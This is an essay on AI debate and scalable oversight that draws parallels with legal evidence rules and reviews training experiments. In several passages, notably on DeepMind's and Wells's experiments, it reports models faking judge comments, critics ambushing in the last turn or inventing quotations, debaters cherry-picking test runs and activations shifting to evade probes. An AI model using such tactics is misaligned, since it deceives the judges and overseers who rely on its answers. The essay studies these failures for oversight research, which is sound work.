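The checklist worked best. One copy of the model lists everything the law requires. A second marks each requirement as satisfied or unaddressed, quoting the fact that satisfies it where there is one. A third reviews this work and decides whether any gap could change the outcome. When a single copy did all three jobs, it withheld a decision in only 75% of the incomplete cases, so dividing the work seems to matter.

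This amounts to a burden of production for each element of a claim. In a debate protocol, the debaters could agree on what must be true for an answer to be right, and the judge could look for evidence on each point. But Colorado's guidance supplied the list of requirements, and many questions in AI debate have no such guidance. The researchers also created the gaps by deleting facts, whereas a debater would try to cover a gap with a persuasive argument.

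Judges can also fail to withhold a verdict when they have all the evidence. Xu gave four newer models the same 150 conflicting claims, instructed them not to pick a side, and included three worked examples. The models still picked a side on 21.3% (Mistral Small 4) to 48.0% (gpt-oss-120b) of the claims. When Xu replaced the instructions with a bare list of the four possible verdicts, all four models picked a side about 60% of the time.

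The models could often detect the conflict. Xu showed them the same evidence in a fresh context and asked only whether it contained material on both sides. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes, with quotations from both sides, for 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had picked a side. Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 28 of 45. The other two models did not answer this question reliably enough for a comparison.

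Making the models list the evidence for and against each claim before deciding helped three of the four. The fourth, GPT-5.6 Terra, then picked a side on 17 fewer conflicting claims but wrongly called 11 one-sided claims conflicting. Xu's percentages also depend on the dataset's labels, which may be unreliable. Two people who independently classified 20 of the claims agreed on only half.

### Deciding in advance what happens in doubt

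If the judge can say "not proven", the developer still has to decide who gets the reward. If both debaters receive half a win, a dishonest debater with a 20% chance of winning does better by confusing the judge. If either the proposer or the critic loses whenever the judge is unsure, the other gains from confusion. The developer can assign the loss to the side that is better able to clear up the doubt.

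*LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) builds such a presumption into a system that finds clauses in commercial contracts. A model first lists the clauses it thinks a contract contains. One AI agent challenges the list, another defends it with quotations, and a third searches the contract independently. If the first two still disagree after two rounds, an arbiter keeps the original finding unless the evidence against it is strong. The system adds a clause to the list only if the debaters agree on it and the independent search confirms it, and it never removes a clause that the search confirms is there.

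In a test on 120 contracts, the number of invented clauses fell from 524 to 287. The share of real clauses that the system missed also fell slightly, from 15.8% to 14.4%. A stricter standard for additions would normally cause more misses, so some of the improvement probably came from the challenges and the independent search. Yadav and Gurugubelli did not test the system without its presumption, so the presumption's share of the improvement is unknown. The debate barely reduced the number of real clauses that the model had described wrongly, from 642 to 641. Yadav and Gurugubelli suggest that the challenger, which used the same model as the original reader, shared its mistaken expectations about what such clauses usually contain.

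## Can forced disclosure stop debaters from hiding evidence?

Forced disclosure can help when a debater would otherwise win by leaving something out, as long as the opponent studies what it receives and shows the judge the part that matters. It helps much less when the judge already has all the evidence but can't follow the reasoning.

### Discovery in civil and criminal cases

In an American civil case, each side can demand documents from the other, send written questions that the other side must answer under oath, and question witnesses before the trial. Requests must be relevant to the dispute, and their cost must be proportionate to what is at stake. O'Keefe pointed out in *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law* that the standard for discovery is looser than the one for admitting evidence, so a side can often obtain documents that the jury will never see. If a party destroys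 electronic records to keep them from its opponent, the judge can tell the jurors to presume that the records would have hurt that party.

Criminal defendants have a narrower constitutional right. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) and later cases, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to hand over evidence that favours the defendant or discredits a prosecution witness if it is "material", meaning there is a reasonable probability that it would change the outcome. Prosecutors apply this test themselves, before the trial and while trying to win it.

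The right also has gaps. Police who lose evidence that might have helped a defendant do not violate the constitution unless they acted in bad faith. Pleading guilty can remove the right. George Alvarez, a ninth-grade student in Texas, pleaded guilty to assaulting an officer. Four years into his sentence, a video emerged that eventually led a Texas court to declare him innocent. But in 2018 a federal appeals court held that the right had not applied to him because he had pleaded guilty.

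Some states have gone further by adopting open-file discovery, which requires prosecutors to hand over nearly everything in the file. Prosecutors then no longer have to guess what might help the defense.

### When silence gives a party away

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that disclosure duties are sometimes unnecessary, and Milgrom and John Roberts extended the argument in 1986. They assumed that a party can hide evidence but not forge it, and that the fact-finder knows the party has it.

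Suppose everyone knows that each company has tested a machine's safety and received a score from 1 to 10, with each score equally likely. Companies with a 10 publish it. Silence then means a score from 1 to 9, or 5 on average, so companies with a 6, 7, 8 or 9 do better to publish too. Now silence means a score from 1 to 5, or 3 on average, so companies with a 4 or 5 also publish. This continues until only companies with a 1 stay silent, and everyone can infer their score.

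The argument fails if a party may have no evidence. Suppose Alice is right in half of 100 disputes. She has conclusive evidence in 80 of them, which supports her in 40 and defeats her in the other 40. In the remaining 20 she has no evidence. If she shows only evidence that supports her, she stays silent in 60 disputes. She is hiding evidence in 40 of those 60, but in each one she can claim that she has none.

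A judge who works this out rules against Alice whenever she is silent. This judge makes 10 mistakes, in the disputes where Alice is right but has no proof. A naive judge who reads nothing into her silence and tosses a coin makes about 30.

If Alice has to disclose everything, only the 20 disputes without evidence remain in doubt, and a coin toss gets about 10 of them wrong. Disclosure prevents about 20 of the naive judge's mistakes but none of the careful judge's, unless there is other evidence. Suppose there is a witness who is right 80% of the time. When Alice can hide evidence and stays silent, a witness on her side raises her chance of being right to only 44%, so the careful judge still rules against her and makes 10 mistakes. With disclosure, the judge can follow the witness in the 20 open disputes and make only 4 mistakes.

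Real fact-finders may be closer to the naive judge, like the referees who split the money in Block and Parker's experiment. Milgrom and Roberts showed that even a naive fact-finder can reach the right decision if the parties have opposing interests and the same information, because one of them will always want to reveal each important fact. AI debate relies on the same idea, and a disclosure duty is one way to ensure the debaters have the same information.

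### What disclosure has achieved in court

The National Registry of Exonerations found that concealment of evidence favourable to the defendant contributed to 44% of the convictions in its first 2,400 exonerations (Amsterdam News, 2020). The share was 61% in murder cases and 27% in child sexual abuse cases. As the ABA Journal noted, these figures do not show how common misconduct is in all cases. They may not even be typical of wrongful convictions, because discovering concealed evidence is one way a convicted person can get a case reopened.

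Open-file discovery should reduce such concealment, but a 2017 study by Ben Grunwald of the open-file laws in North Carolina and Texas found no benefit to defendants in charges, plea bargains or sentences. This doesn't show whether the laws made verdicts more accurate. They could have saved a few innocent people from conviction without noticeably changing the averages, and seeing a complete file may also persuade some guilty defendants to accept a plea bargain.

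Grunwald suspected that defence lawyers lacked the time and money to use the files. Braun, Wright and Turner (2025), in *Defense Use of Digital Discovery in Criminal Cases*, checked whether lawyers opened them at all. Prosecutors in four Texas counties shared evidence through an online platform that logged downloads. The researchers examined 64,413 felony cases closed between 2018 and 2020. The defence lawyer opened nothing in about 15% of cases overall, with county figures ranging from 4% to 27%. Between 36% and 61% of the lawyers had at least one such case.

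Even these figures probably understate the problem. Braun and colleagues counted a case as accessed if the lawyer downloaded a single file, which doesn't show that anybody read it. The researchers point to low flat fees, heavy caseloads and the growing volume of digital evidence as possible causes. Some defendants in jail also reportedly told their lawyers to skip the evidence so they could accept a plea offer quickly.

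Civil discovery can be slow and expensive, and both sides can abuse it. One party may demand far more than it needs, hoping its opponent will settle to avoid the cost. The other may hand over so many documents that the damaging one is hard to find.

Parties can also dispute whether they must disclose anything. In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) examined lawsuits about AI and other automated systems. Companies argued that their code was a trade secret, that producing it would cost too much, or that the other side had not shown a need for it. That last argument can be impossible to answer, because the other side may have to see the evidence before it can show why it needs it.

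Courts declined to order disclosure of the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence, in 21 of the 24 proceedings where the parties disputed access to it. In one of the 21, a California court thought that published descriptions of the method were enough. The history of a similar program, FST, suggests otherwise. After a court ordered the release of its code, an audit found that FST ignored some weakly informative parts of the DNA. The documentation did not mention this choice, which later turned out to overstate the likelihood of guilt.

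### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

In the best-known debate experiments, both debaters could read a science-fiction story, but the judge saw only the parts they chose to quote. In court terms, the debaters had complete discovery from each other.

In the 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues, each debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters quoted from the story. The software highlighted exact quotations, so the judge knew they were genuine. The average debate revealed only 3.5% of the story.

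Judges saw more of the story in consultancy (5.8% on average) than in debate, but were less accurate. In 52% of their mistakes in consultancy, they had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. They could ask for it, but they didn't know which passage they needed or whether it existed. This is the weakness in the silence argument, since a consultant can say that the story doesn't settle the point. In debate, an opponent who has read the story can quote the missing passage.

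Khan, Hughes and colleagues ran a larger experiment with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). A tool compared each quotation with the story and marked it verified only if it matched exactly.

| What the judge had | Human judges correct | Model judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| A consultancy | 78% | 54% |
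| A debate | 88% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also found that, for questions a text can answer, verified quotations helped the judge more than arguments did. They used GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and judge. The judge was most accurate when debaters could only quote, less accurate when they could also argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. With argument alone, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story.

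Verification has limits. Model judges sometimes believed unverified quotations even though the researchers had told them not to. A developer could remove these quotations before the judge reads the debate. When human judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, the most common cause was a weak case from the honest debater, usually because it had chosen poor quotations. Like the Texas lawyers, these debaters had access to the evidence but did not use it well.

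### When the judge has the same information

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine kinds of task, with weaker models as judges. On the three tasks where an article was hidden from them, judges did better after a debate than when they answered alone, but judges who could read the article did better still. The other tasks, which included mathematics, logic and science questions, had no hidden text, and debate gave judges little or no advantage over answering alone.

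If a judge can read the relevant document, a developer should probably just provide it. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) calls the hidden text an artificial barrier and notes that most positive findings about debate depend on it. Elasky and colleagues similarly think some earlier gains came from finding evidence for the judge rather than helping the judge check an answer. Even when their own judges saw the whole problem and the proposed solution, a critic helped in three of five pairings.

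Other recent studies used real-world questions instead of fiction. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people who judged claims about COVID-19 became 6.9 points more accurate after a debate and 1.3 points less accurate after a consultancy. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiment, no debater had a privileged text, and debate helped human judges. The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be due to chance.

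Hidden evidence remains a realistic problem for larger tasks, because a person can read a short story but not every file in a million-line program or every log from months of automated research.

### What AI debaters could disclose

A developer has an advantage over a court because it can record everything a debater reads and every tool it uses. It can then send the whole record to the opponent automatically, as in open-file discovery, without relying on the debater to judge which items would help the other side, as *Brady* relies on prosecutors to do.

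It makes sense to send most of this material to the opponent rather than directly to the judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes a judge who tests a claim by checking randomly chosen details. If a conference schedule violates one of its J requirements, a single random check finds the violation with probability 1/J. The same method works poorly for a long text with one decisive passage. The stories in Michael and colleagues' experiment averaged 27,700 characters, or about 111 passages of 250 characters. A judge who read ten of these at random would find the decisive one about 9% of the time, whereas an opponent who had read the whole story could go straight to it.

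| Material | Who should see it | Can the developer verify it? | Tested in debates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | The opponent in full, the judge in quotations | Yes, against a stored copy | Yes, with stories and articles |
| Tool outputs | The opponent in full, the judge when a debater cites them | Yes, if the system logs every use | Apparently not |
| Private reasoning | A separate reviewer | Only that the model wrote it | Apparently not |
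| Alternative answers and drafts | The opponent | Yes, if the developer collects them | Apparently not |
| Internal activations | The opponent or a separate reviewer | The numbers, but not what they mean | Apparently not |

Even for sources, researchers have not tested a duty to disclose. In the hidden-text experiments, both debaters always had the same text, as they would after full disclosure, so nobody measured how much worse judges would do if one debater had a document that the other lacked. Researchers could easily test this by giving the dishonest debater an extra document and varying whether that debater has to share it.

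Sharing sources would not stop every kind of selection. Holland and colleagues point out that a debater can choose among true claims to convey something the judge was not asked to assess. An opponent with the same documents has no reason to object if this choice doesn't affect the verdict. Debaters who know the opponent will read everything they open may also avoid opening documents that could hurt them.

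Without a complete log of tool outputs, including search results, calculations and the results of running code, a debater could repeat a test until it gives the result they want and then report only that run. If a faulty program passes an unreliable test 20% of the time, ten attempts will produce at least one pass 89% of the time. With the log, the opponent can point out the failures. But debaters may then learn to run fewer tests, or to choose tests that the program is sure to pass. Requiring both debaters to use a fixed testing budget would reduce the first problem, and letting the opponent choose some of the tests would reduce the second.

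The log should include the code a debater ran, since a description can omit the important choice, as FST's documentation did. A debater might also run thousands of useless tests to hide the one that matters. The developer could limit the number of tests or give the opponent time to search the log. The developer could also check which entries the opponent opened.

Private reasoning is the text a model writes before it gives its answer. In the 2024 experiments by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues, debaters could reason privately, and neither the opponent nor the judge saw what they wrote. Showing this reasoning to the opponent might expose a debater who had written that its own answer was wrong. It would also expose an honest debater's passing doubts, which a dishonest opponent could quote out of context.

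If debaters lose because of notes like these, training will teach them to write notes that look good to an opponent, and the developer will lose a useful way to notice misbehaviour. The US Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947), where it protected lawyers' notes from discovery partly because lawyers would otherwise stop writing things down.

A model's written reasoning also may not show how it reached its answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites evidence that such reasoning can leave out factors that biased the answer. It would be safer to have a separate reviewer read the notes and to keep the review from affecting the debater's reward. Researchers could also show the notes to opponents in a sample of debates that aren't used for training, to test whether this helps the judge.

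Alternative answers would show how consistent a model's answers were before it had a side to defend. The developer could ask twenty fresh copies of the model the same question and give all the answers to the opponent. If twelve copies chose A and eight chose B, the opponent could look for the reasons behind B. Showing the count to the judge is riskier, because the judge might follow the majority without examining the arguments. If training penalised disagreement between copies, the model could learn to give the same answer every time, even when it is wrong.

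Discarded drafts may be just as revealing. In Khan and colleagues' main experiments, each debater produced sixteen versions of an argument, and another model picked the most persuasive. The opponent never saw the other fifteen, any of which could have contained an admission missing from the chosen version. If disclosing drafts hurt debaters during training, they might learn to write sixteen equally guarded ones.

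Activations are the numbers a model computes while processing text. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to estimate from these numbers whether the model represents a statement as true or false. A debater can't fake its activations just by choosing different words, so they may reveal more than its notes. A judge could not interpret the raw numbers, but an opponent with a probe might use them to find a claim worth attacking. OpenAI's researchers suggested letting two copies of a model share computation, which would give each debater similar access.

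However, a probe can be wrong. If a debater loses whenever a probe flags a claim, training could also alter the debater's activations until the probe no longer flags the false claims it still makes. A developer who wants to keep using the probe to check the model should therefore test this kind of disclosure outside training first.

Sharing activations is practical when one developer runs both debaters. If the models belong to different companies, each company may refuse to share them for the reasons companies give in court. Cen and colleagues argue that one form of access can sometimes replace another. For example, someone who can't inspect a system may learn enough by asking it many questions. The companies could keep their activations private and still let each debater question saved copies of the other.

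## Do limits on length, speaking order and a right of reply help?

Limiting the length of critiques seems to have kept debate training working as intended in the largest experiment so far, and a right of reply helped when the judge was weak. Speaking order can also change who wins, with some judges favouring the first speaker and others the last. Courts regulate all three but mostly leave the details to the trial judge.

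### How courts control argument

Rule 611(a) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence requires trial judges to exercise reasonable control over how, and in what order, lawyers question witnesses and present evidence, in order to help find the truth, save time and protect witnesses from harassment. The drafters wrote in their note in the U.S. Code (2010) that detailed rules were neither desirable nor feasible.

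*Possible Amendment to Rule 611(a)* (Capra, 2021) reviews how courts used the rule over five years. Trial judges cut off a cross-examination after hours of largely irrelevant questions and refused to let a jury watch an hour-long video that proved little. One court threw out exhibits that a party called teaching aids, because they contained arguments that exceeded the page limit. Trial judges can also set time limits for presenting evidence (vLex, *§ 20.08 Key Points*).

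Closing arguments in federal criminal trials follow a fixed order. Under the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure's *Rule 29.1* (2015), the prosecution argues first, the defence answers, and the prosecution replies. The usual reason for giving the prosecution the last word is that it bears the burden of proof. Not everyone accepts this. A member of the public asked the federal rules committee to abolish the prosecution's reply, citing the case made by Mitchell (2000), in *Why Should the Prosecutor Get the Last Word?*

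Courts also try to stop the last speaker from saving an argument until nobody can answer it. Judge Wilkinson (2020), writing for a federal appeals court, held that a trial judge was wrong to let prosecutors skip their first closing argument and still give a reply. *Rule 29.1* of the Tennessee Rules of Criminal Procedure requires the prosecution's first closing argument to cover its whole theory of the case. When prosecutors in a federal drug trial raised a new theory in their reply, the trial judge let the defence speak again, according to the appeal decision on FindLaw.

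### Does it pay to speak first or last?

In a 1959 experiment, the psychologists Norman Miller and Donald Campbell presented students with both sides of a civil trial and varied the timing. When the students received both sides together and gave their opinions a week later, the first side had an advantage. When they received the sides a week apart and gave their opinions immediately after the second, that side had an advantage. The order made no clear difference when the students received both sides together and decided at once, as the judge of an AI debate normally does.

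Later experiments suggest that order can matter even then. The human judges in Liu and colleagues' study seemed to favour the first speaker. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), an AI judge favoured the second speaker.

In that experiment, four language models debated 145 moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion in front of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words. The researchers compared two formats:

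- In a sequential debate, the second debater reads the first debater's argument before answering it in the same round.
- In a simultaneous debate, both debaters write at once and see only the arguments from earlier rounds.

In a sequential debate, the second debater has one more opportunity to attack, and the first can't answer the final turn. In five of the six model pairings, the second debater won significantly more than half of the 290 sequential debates.

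Some of the second speaker's advantage may come from how the debaters got their sides. One debater in each pair chose a side after reading about a judge who disagreed with the debater's own views, but the actual judge wasn't told to hold the described views. Models often switched to the side they expected the described judge to like, and they were less persuasive when they argued against their own views. If the debater who chose usually spoke first, these switches could explain part of the advantage. The questions also had no agreed right answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much speaking order reduces accuracy.

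The arguments in a simultaneous debate still have to appear on the page in some order, so Carro and colleagues showed the judge each debate twice, with the order swapped, and averaged the verdicts. They couldn't do this with sequential debates, because a reply makes no sense before the argument it answers. In their 2026 experiment on scientific and technical claims, they used only simultaneous debates, to avoid favouring the second speaker.

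Swapping the order of the arguments removes the average advantage of one position, but it doesn't make the judge more discerning. A judge who always chooses the second argument on the page will give each debater one win, whatever they wrote. This is still better for training than a consistent advantage, because it gives neither debater a reason to prefer a wrong answer.

A proposer and a critic can't start at the same time, since the critic needs a solution to criticise. The developer has to decide who speaks last and how much each may say.

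### Google DeepMind's training experiment

Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems similar to those in a leading American school competition. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that they did not train. It could solve about 67% of the test problems on its own. The trained model started slightly below that level but soon exceeded it.

The same model learned to play both the proposer and the critic, and it could reason privately in either role. After reading the solution and the critique, the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If it voted yes six times, the proposer earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

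They tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the wrong answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts, and FN the right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often scores 0.

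For example, suppose 75 of 100 answers are right. A judge who accepts 70 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones is correct 85% of the time and has an MCC of 0.58. A judge who accepts 72 right answers and 20 wrong ones is correct 77% of the time, but has an MCC of only 0.26. The coefficient therefore makes it easier to detect when a judge has started to approve almost everything.

Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily during training. The proposer learned to insert fake comments from the judge or a critic. It did so about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete, and almost always by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

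With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the proposer did not develop these tricks. On problems outside the training set, the critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. A model trained directly on the right answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

The difference of two percentage points is small, and the researchers admit that their statistics overstate its certainty. Debate's main advantage was that accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. This matters because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

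### What the word limits did

When the critic could win almost every problem by writing at length, the proposer had little to learn from, because it gets no more reward for losing with a right answer than with a wrong one.

Kenton and colleagues then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. The critic's instructions stated the limit, and its reward fell in proportion to any excess. The proposer's solution had no word limit. Peak accuracy was similar at all three lengths, but with 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold text and occasionally dominated the debate.

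The researchers warn that a short limit can stop a critic from explaining a subtle error clearly. They did not measure this effect, but the similar results at 50 and 150 words suggest that it was small within that range. This may be because a critic can point out many mistakes in competition mathematics in a sentence or two. A flaw in a large program or a long series of experiments may take much more explaining. A trial judge can allow more time for a difficult point, but a fixed word limit allows no such exception.

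Limiting the proposer worked less well. In a version without a critic, the researchers asked the proposer to write numbered steps, each with a character limit, so the judge could check them one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than it did without the format. The researchers suspect that following the format took effort away from the mathematics.

Word limits also didn't make the critic honest. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, and it often did so early in training. By the end it rarely did, because it earned reward only when the judge rejected the solution. Late in training, it sometimes identified steps the proposer had skipped and sometimes quibbled about the wording of the problem. The rewards also overrode bad instructions. Proposers told to give wrong answers learned to solve the problems and reached about the same peak accuracy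 as the others.

### When a reply helps

To test whether a weaker judge would need more help, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its written response to fewer than fifty words. This judge's accuracy held up best when the proposer could answer the critic, less well with a critic alone, and worst with no critic. With the rebuttal, the weaker judge was almost as accurate as the normal judge was with a critic alone. Preliminary runs with the normal judge showed no benefit from a rebuttal.

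In these longer debates, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem, and the proposer replied with accusations in capital letters. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics than it did without a rebuttal. The proposer's reply may have worked somewhat like redirect examination.

Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals made no measurable difference to verdicts, but they didn't train the debaters. Gould and colleagues (2026) at Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, imitated training by generating many arguments and selecting the ones that did best with the judge.

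For each problem, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model then estimated the proposer's chance of being right in every resulting debate. The researchers calculated what would happen if the proposer drew n solutions at random and submitted the one that scored best. If there are N solutions and one of them ranks r-th from the bottom, the proposer submits it with probability

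P = (r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions, the proposer submits the highest-scoring one 2% of the time when n is 1 and 18% of the time when n is 10. Increasing n, like training, makes successful outputs more common. Generating the arguments cost about $500 per problem, and the main results cover only 28 problems.

On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's opinion alone raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Rebuttals also helped on visual puzzles, but they reduced accuracy on formal proofs.

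The improvement might have come from the extra text in a longer debate. To check this, Arcadia Alignment gave proposers without an opponent as much additional room to think as the longest debate had used. Debate still did better on programs and puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on formal proofs.

The transcripts also show how a right of reply could protect a wrong answer. One program used a formula for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point in a network. For three points in a row, starting in the middle, the formula gives 6. When one critic also calculated 6, the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. Another critic calculated 4 and called the formula wrong, and the judge gave the program no chance.

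The correct figure is 5, because it takes one move to reach an end and an average of four more to reach the other. The program was therefore wrong, but so was the critic's counterexample. If the proposer had been able to reply, it could have truthfully pointed out the critic's mistake and perhaps saved the faulty program from rejection.

These critics had no way to reason privately before writing. They often raised several false objections before finding a real flaw, and by then the judge had reason to distrust them. A critic that thinks privately and then writes briefly can avoid this.

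The two teams' results differ on whether the critic needs to improve alongside the proposer. Arcadia Alignment found that selecting the most effective critiques made no measurable difference to accuracy on average. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, training against a critic that never learned was no better than training without a critic.

One possible reason is that selection works on one problem at a time, whereas a model in training can discover a trick on one problem and use it on the next. A fixed critic cannot adapt to the trick. Kenton and colleagues also found signs that ways of fooling the judge carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does.

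### When the critic has the last word

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the proposer became more accurate while the critic learned to exploit the judge. Wells and colleagues also trained debaters on competition mathematics, using a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, with a weaker 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. In the longest version of the debate, the critic spoke after the solution and again after the proposer's rebuttal.

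The critic learned to call a solution correct in its first turn and then attack it in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply. It used harsh language to call solutions incomplete or inadequate, even when they were right. After about 50 training steps, the weaker judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

The proposer could still improve because training compared several of its attempts at the same problem. If the judge accepted only 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, for example, right answers would still receive more reward on average, so training would continue to favour them.

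Kenton and colleagues attribute the different outcome partly to the choice of problems. The other team used an easier set, most of which the Qwen model could solve. Kenton and colleagues think this led that team to weaken the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens, or word fragments. Kenton's team used harder problems and more capable models.

The length of the critiques may also matter. The other team allowed up to 768 tokens per turn, roughly 500 to 600 words, several times the 150-word limit in the DeepMind experiment. The critic also had the last word in DeepMind's main experiment, so speaking last can't be the whole explanation. Nobody seems to have varied these features one at a time, and the other team's published curves come from a single random seed.

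The critic's change of position resembles the tactic that Judge Wilkinson ruled out, in which prosecutors save their argument for a turn the defence can't answer. A debate protocol could follow Tennessee and require the critic to state every objection in its first turn. A separate model could then remove new objections from the last turn, or give the proposer another reply whenever one appears. Both approaches depend on that model to recognise new objections, and a critic may learn in training to disguise them as old ones.

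Wells and colleagues suggested that both debaters write their final statements at the same time, or that the critic be penalised heavily when the proposer shows that an objection is spurious. Simultaneous final statements would remove the critic's advantage, but both debaters could then save an attack for the end, so the ban on new objections would have to apply to both.

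## Does a jury do better than a single judge?

A jury does better than a single judge if its members are usually right and make different mistakes. When people judged AI debates, majority votes were somewhat more accurate than individual verdicts. Panels of AI models have gained little, because models tend to get the same questions wrong.

### When a majority beats its members

Suppose three judges vote on a question with two possible answers, and each is right with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

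P = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three judges decide independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority is right 64.8% of the time, but this falls to 35.2% if each judge is right only 40% of the time. Adding judges strengthens both effects, and with eleven the figures are about 75% and 25%. Condorcet published the first result of this kind in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* reviews later versions and their assumptions.

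Good average accuracy isn't enough. Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time on two thirds of the questions, but only 20% of the time on the rest, where a common misconception misleads people.

| Number of judges | Ordinary questions | Misleading questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 60% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 10.4% | 63.2% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 1.2% | 66.3% |

The average never exceeds two thirds, however many judges vote. Debaters who can steer the argument towards the misleading questions would fool a single judge 80% of the time and an eleven-member jury almost every time.

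### Jury size and unanimity in court

In *Williams v. Florida* (1970), the US Supreme Court allowed juries of six instead of the traditional twelve. Smith and Saks, in *The Case for Overturning Williams v. Florida and the Six-Person Jury*, explain that the Court made the minimum size depend on how well smaller juries perform, which is a question for research. When the Court later ruled out juries of five, no study had compared them with juries of six, according to *Jury Size and Verdict Consistency*, and Justice Powell conceded that "a line has to be drawn somewhere".

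*Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Jury Size* (Saks and Marti, 1997) combined 17 studies, covering 2,061 juries, that compared juries of six and twelve. The larger juries were more likely to include members of minority groups, deliberated longer and more often failed to reach a verdict. They may also have remembered testimony better. These differences could plausibly affect accuracy, but they don't show which size of jury was right more often.

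Dunn (1993) compared accuracy by giving 232 students a trial transcript and having them decide alone or in juries of four, six or twelve. The juries of twelve reached the correct verdict most often. But the study used only one case and apparently about ten juries of each size, so a few verdicts could account for the difference.

A larger jury is also more likely to include somebody who sees what the others miss. If one person in ten would notice a certain flaw, a randomly chosen jury of six has a 47% chance of including one, and a jury of twelve has a 72% chance. That juror still has to convince the others, and the initial balance of opinion consistently affects the verdict. Deliberation can spread one juror's insight, but it also makes the jurors' votes less independent.

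American juries must be unanimous to convict someone of a serious crime. If twelve jurors each had an 80% chance of being right and never spoke to each other, they would all choose the right answer only 7% of the time. Most unanimous verdicts therefore probably require some jurors to change their minds, because of either a good argument or pressure.

Unanimity can even be a warning sign. *When Consensus Acquits* analyses a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, under which a defendant was acquitted if every judge voted to convict. The rule makes sense if something could have misled or corrupted all the judges together.

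Suppose twelve jurors judge independently in 95% of debates, each with an 80% chance of being right. In the other 5%, a dishonest debater uses a trick that fools all of them. Unanimous correct verdicts occur in about 6.5% of debates and unanimous wrong ones in 5%, so a unanimous verdict is wrong 43% of the time. A ten-to-two vote can happen only when the trick is absent, so it is almost always right. A developer could send unanimous verdicts on difficult questions for closer review.

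### Can jury selection remove bias?

Before an American jury trial, the judge and usually the lawyers question potential jurors and remove some of them. Lawyers can reject a limited number without giving a reason, although *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986) bars prosecutors from rejecting jurors because of their race. Each lawyer wants jurors who favour their own side, so any gain in the jury's accuracy depends on the two lawyers' choices balancing each other.

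Jury selection also depends on someone being able to tell how a juror leans. *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning* (2026) compares human and algorithmic attempts to do this. Even perfect predictions would not show whether the chosen jury reaches more accurate verdicts, and there seems to be little direct evidence on that.

Jury selection can't remove a bias that everyone shares, because there are no unbiased people to choose. Liu and colleagues cite research in which even trained judges were prone to anchoring, hindsight bias and statistical mistakes.

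### Human juries in AI debates

Carro and colleagues tested juries with questions on ten scientific and technical topics. In one debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. One correctly said that the government had banned them, and the other said that it had only funded research and then lost interest. The 507 human participants first answered a general question about their topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist, so that the researchers could compare people who began with a true general belief with those who began with a false one.

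When people judged alone, debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. It corrected 21% of them and misled only 4%. Consultancy did not make people more accurate, but it raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The researchers formed 72 juries, each made up of three people who had read the same debate. The members never voted together, and the researchers combined their answers afterwards. Majority voting was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after. Giving more weight to confident answers produced accuracy of 45.8% before the debate and 65.3% after. Both increases were statistically significant.

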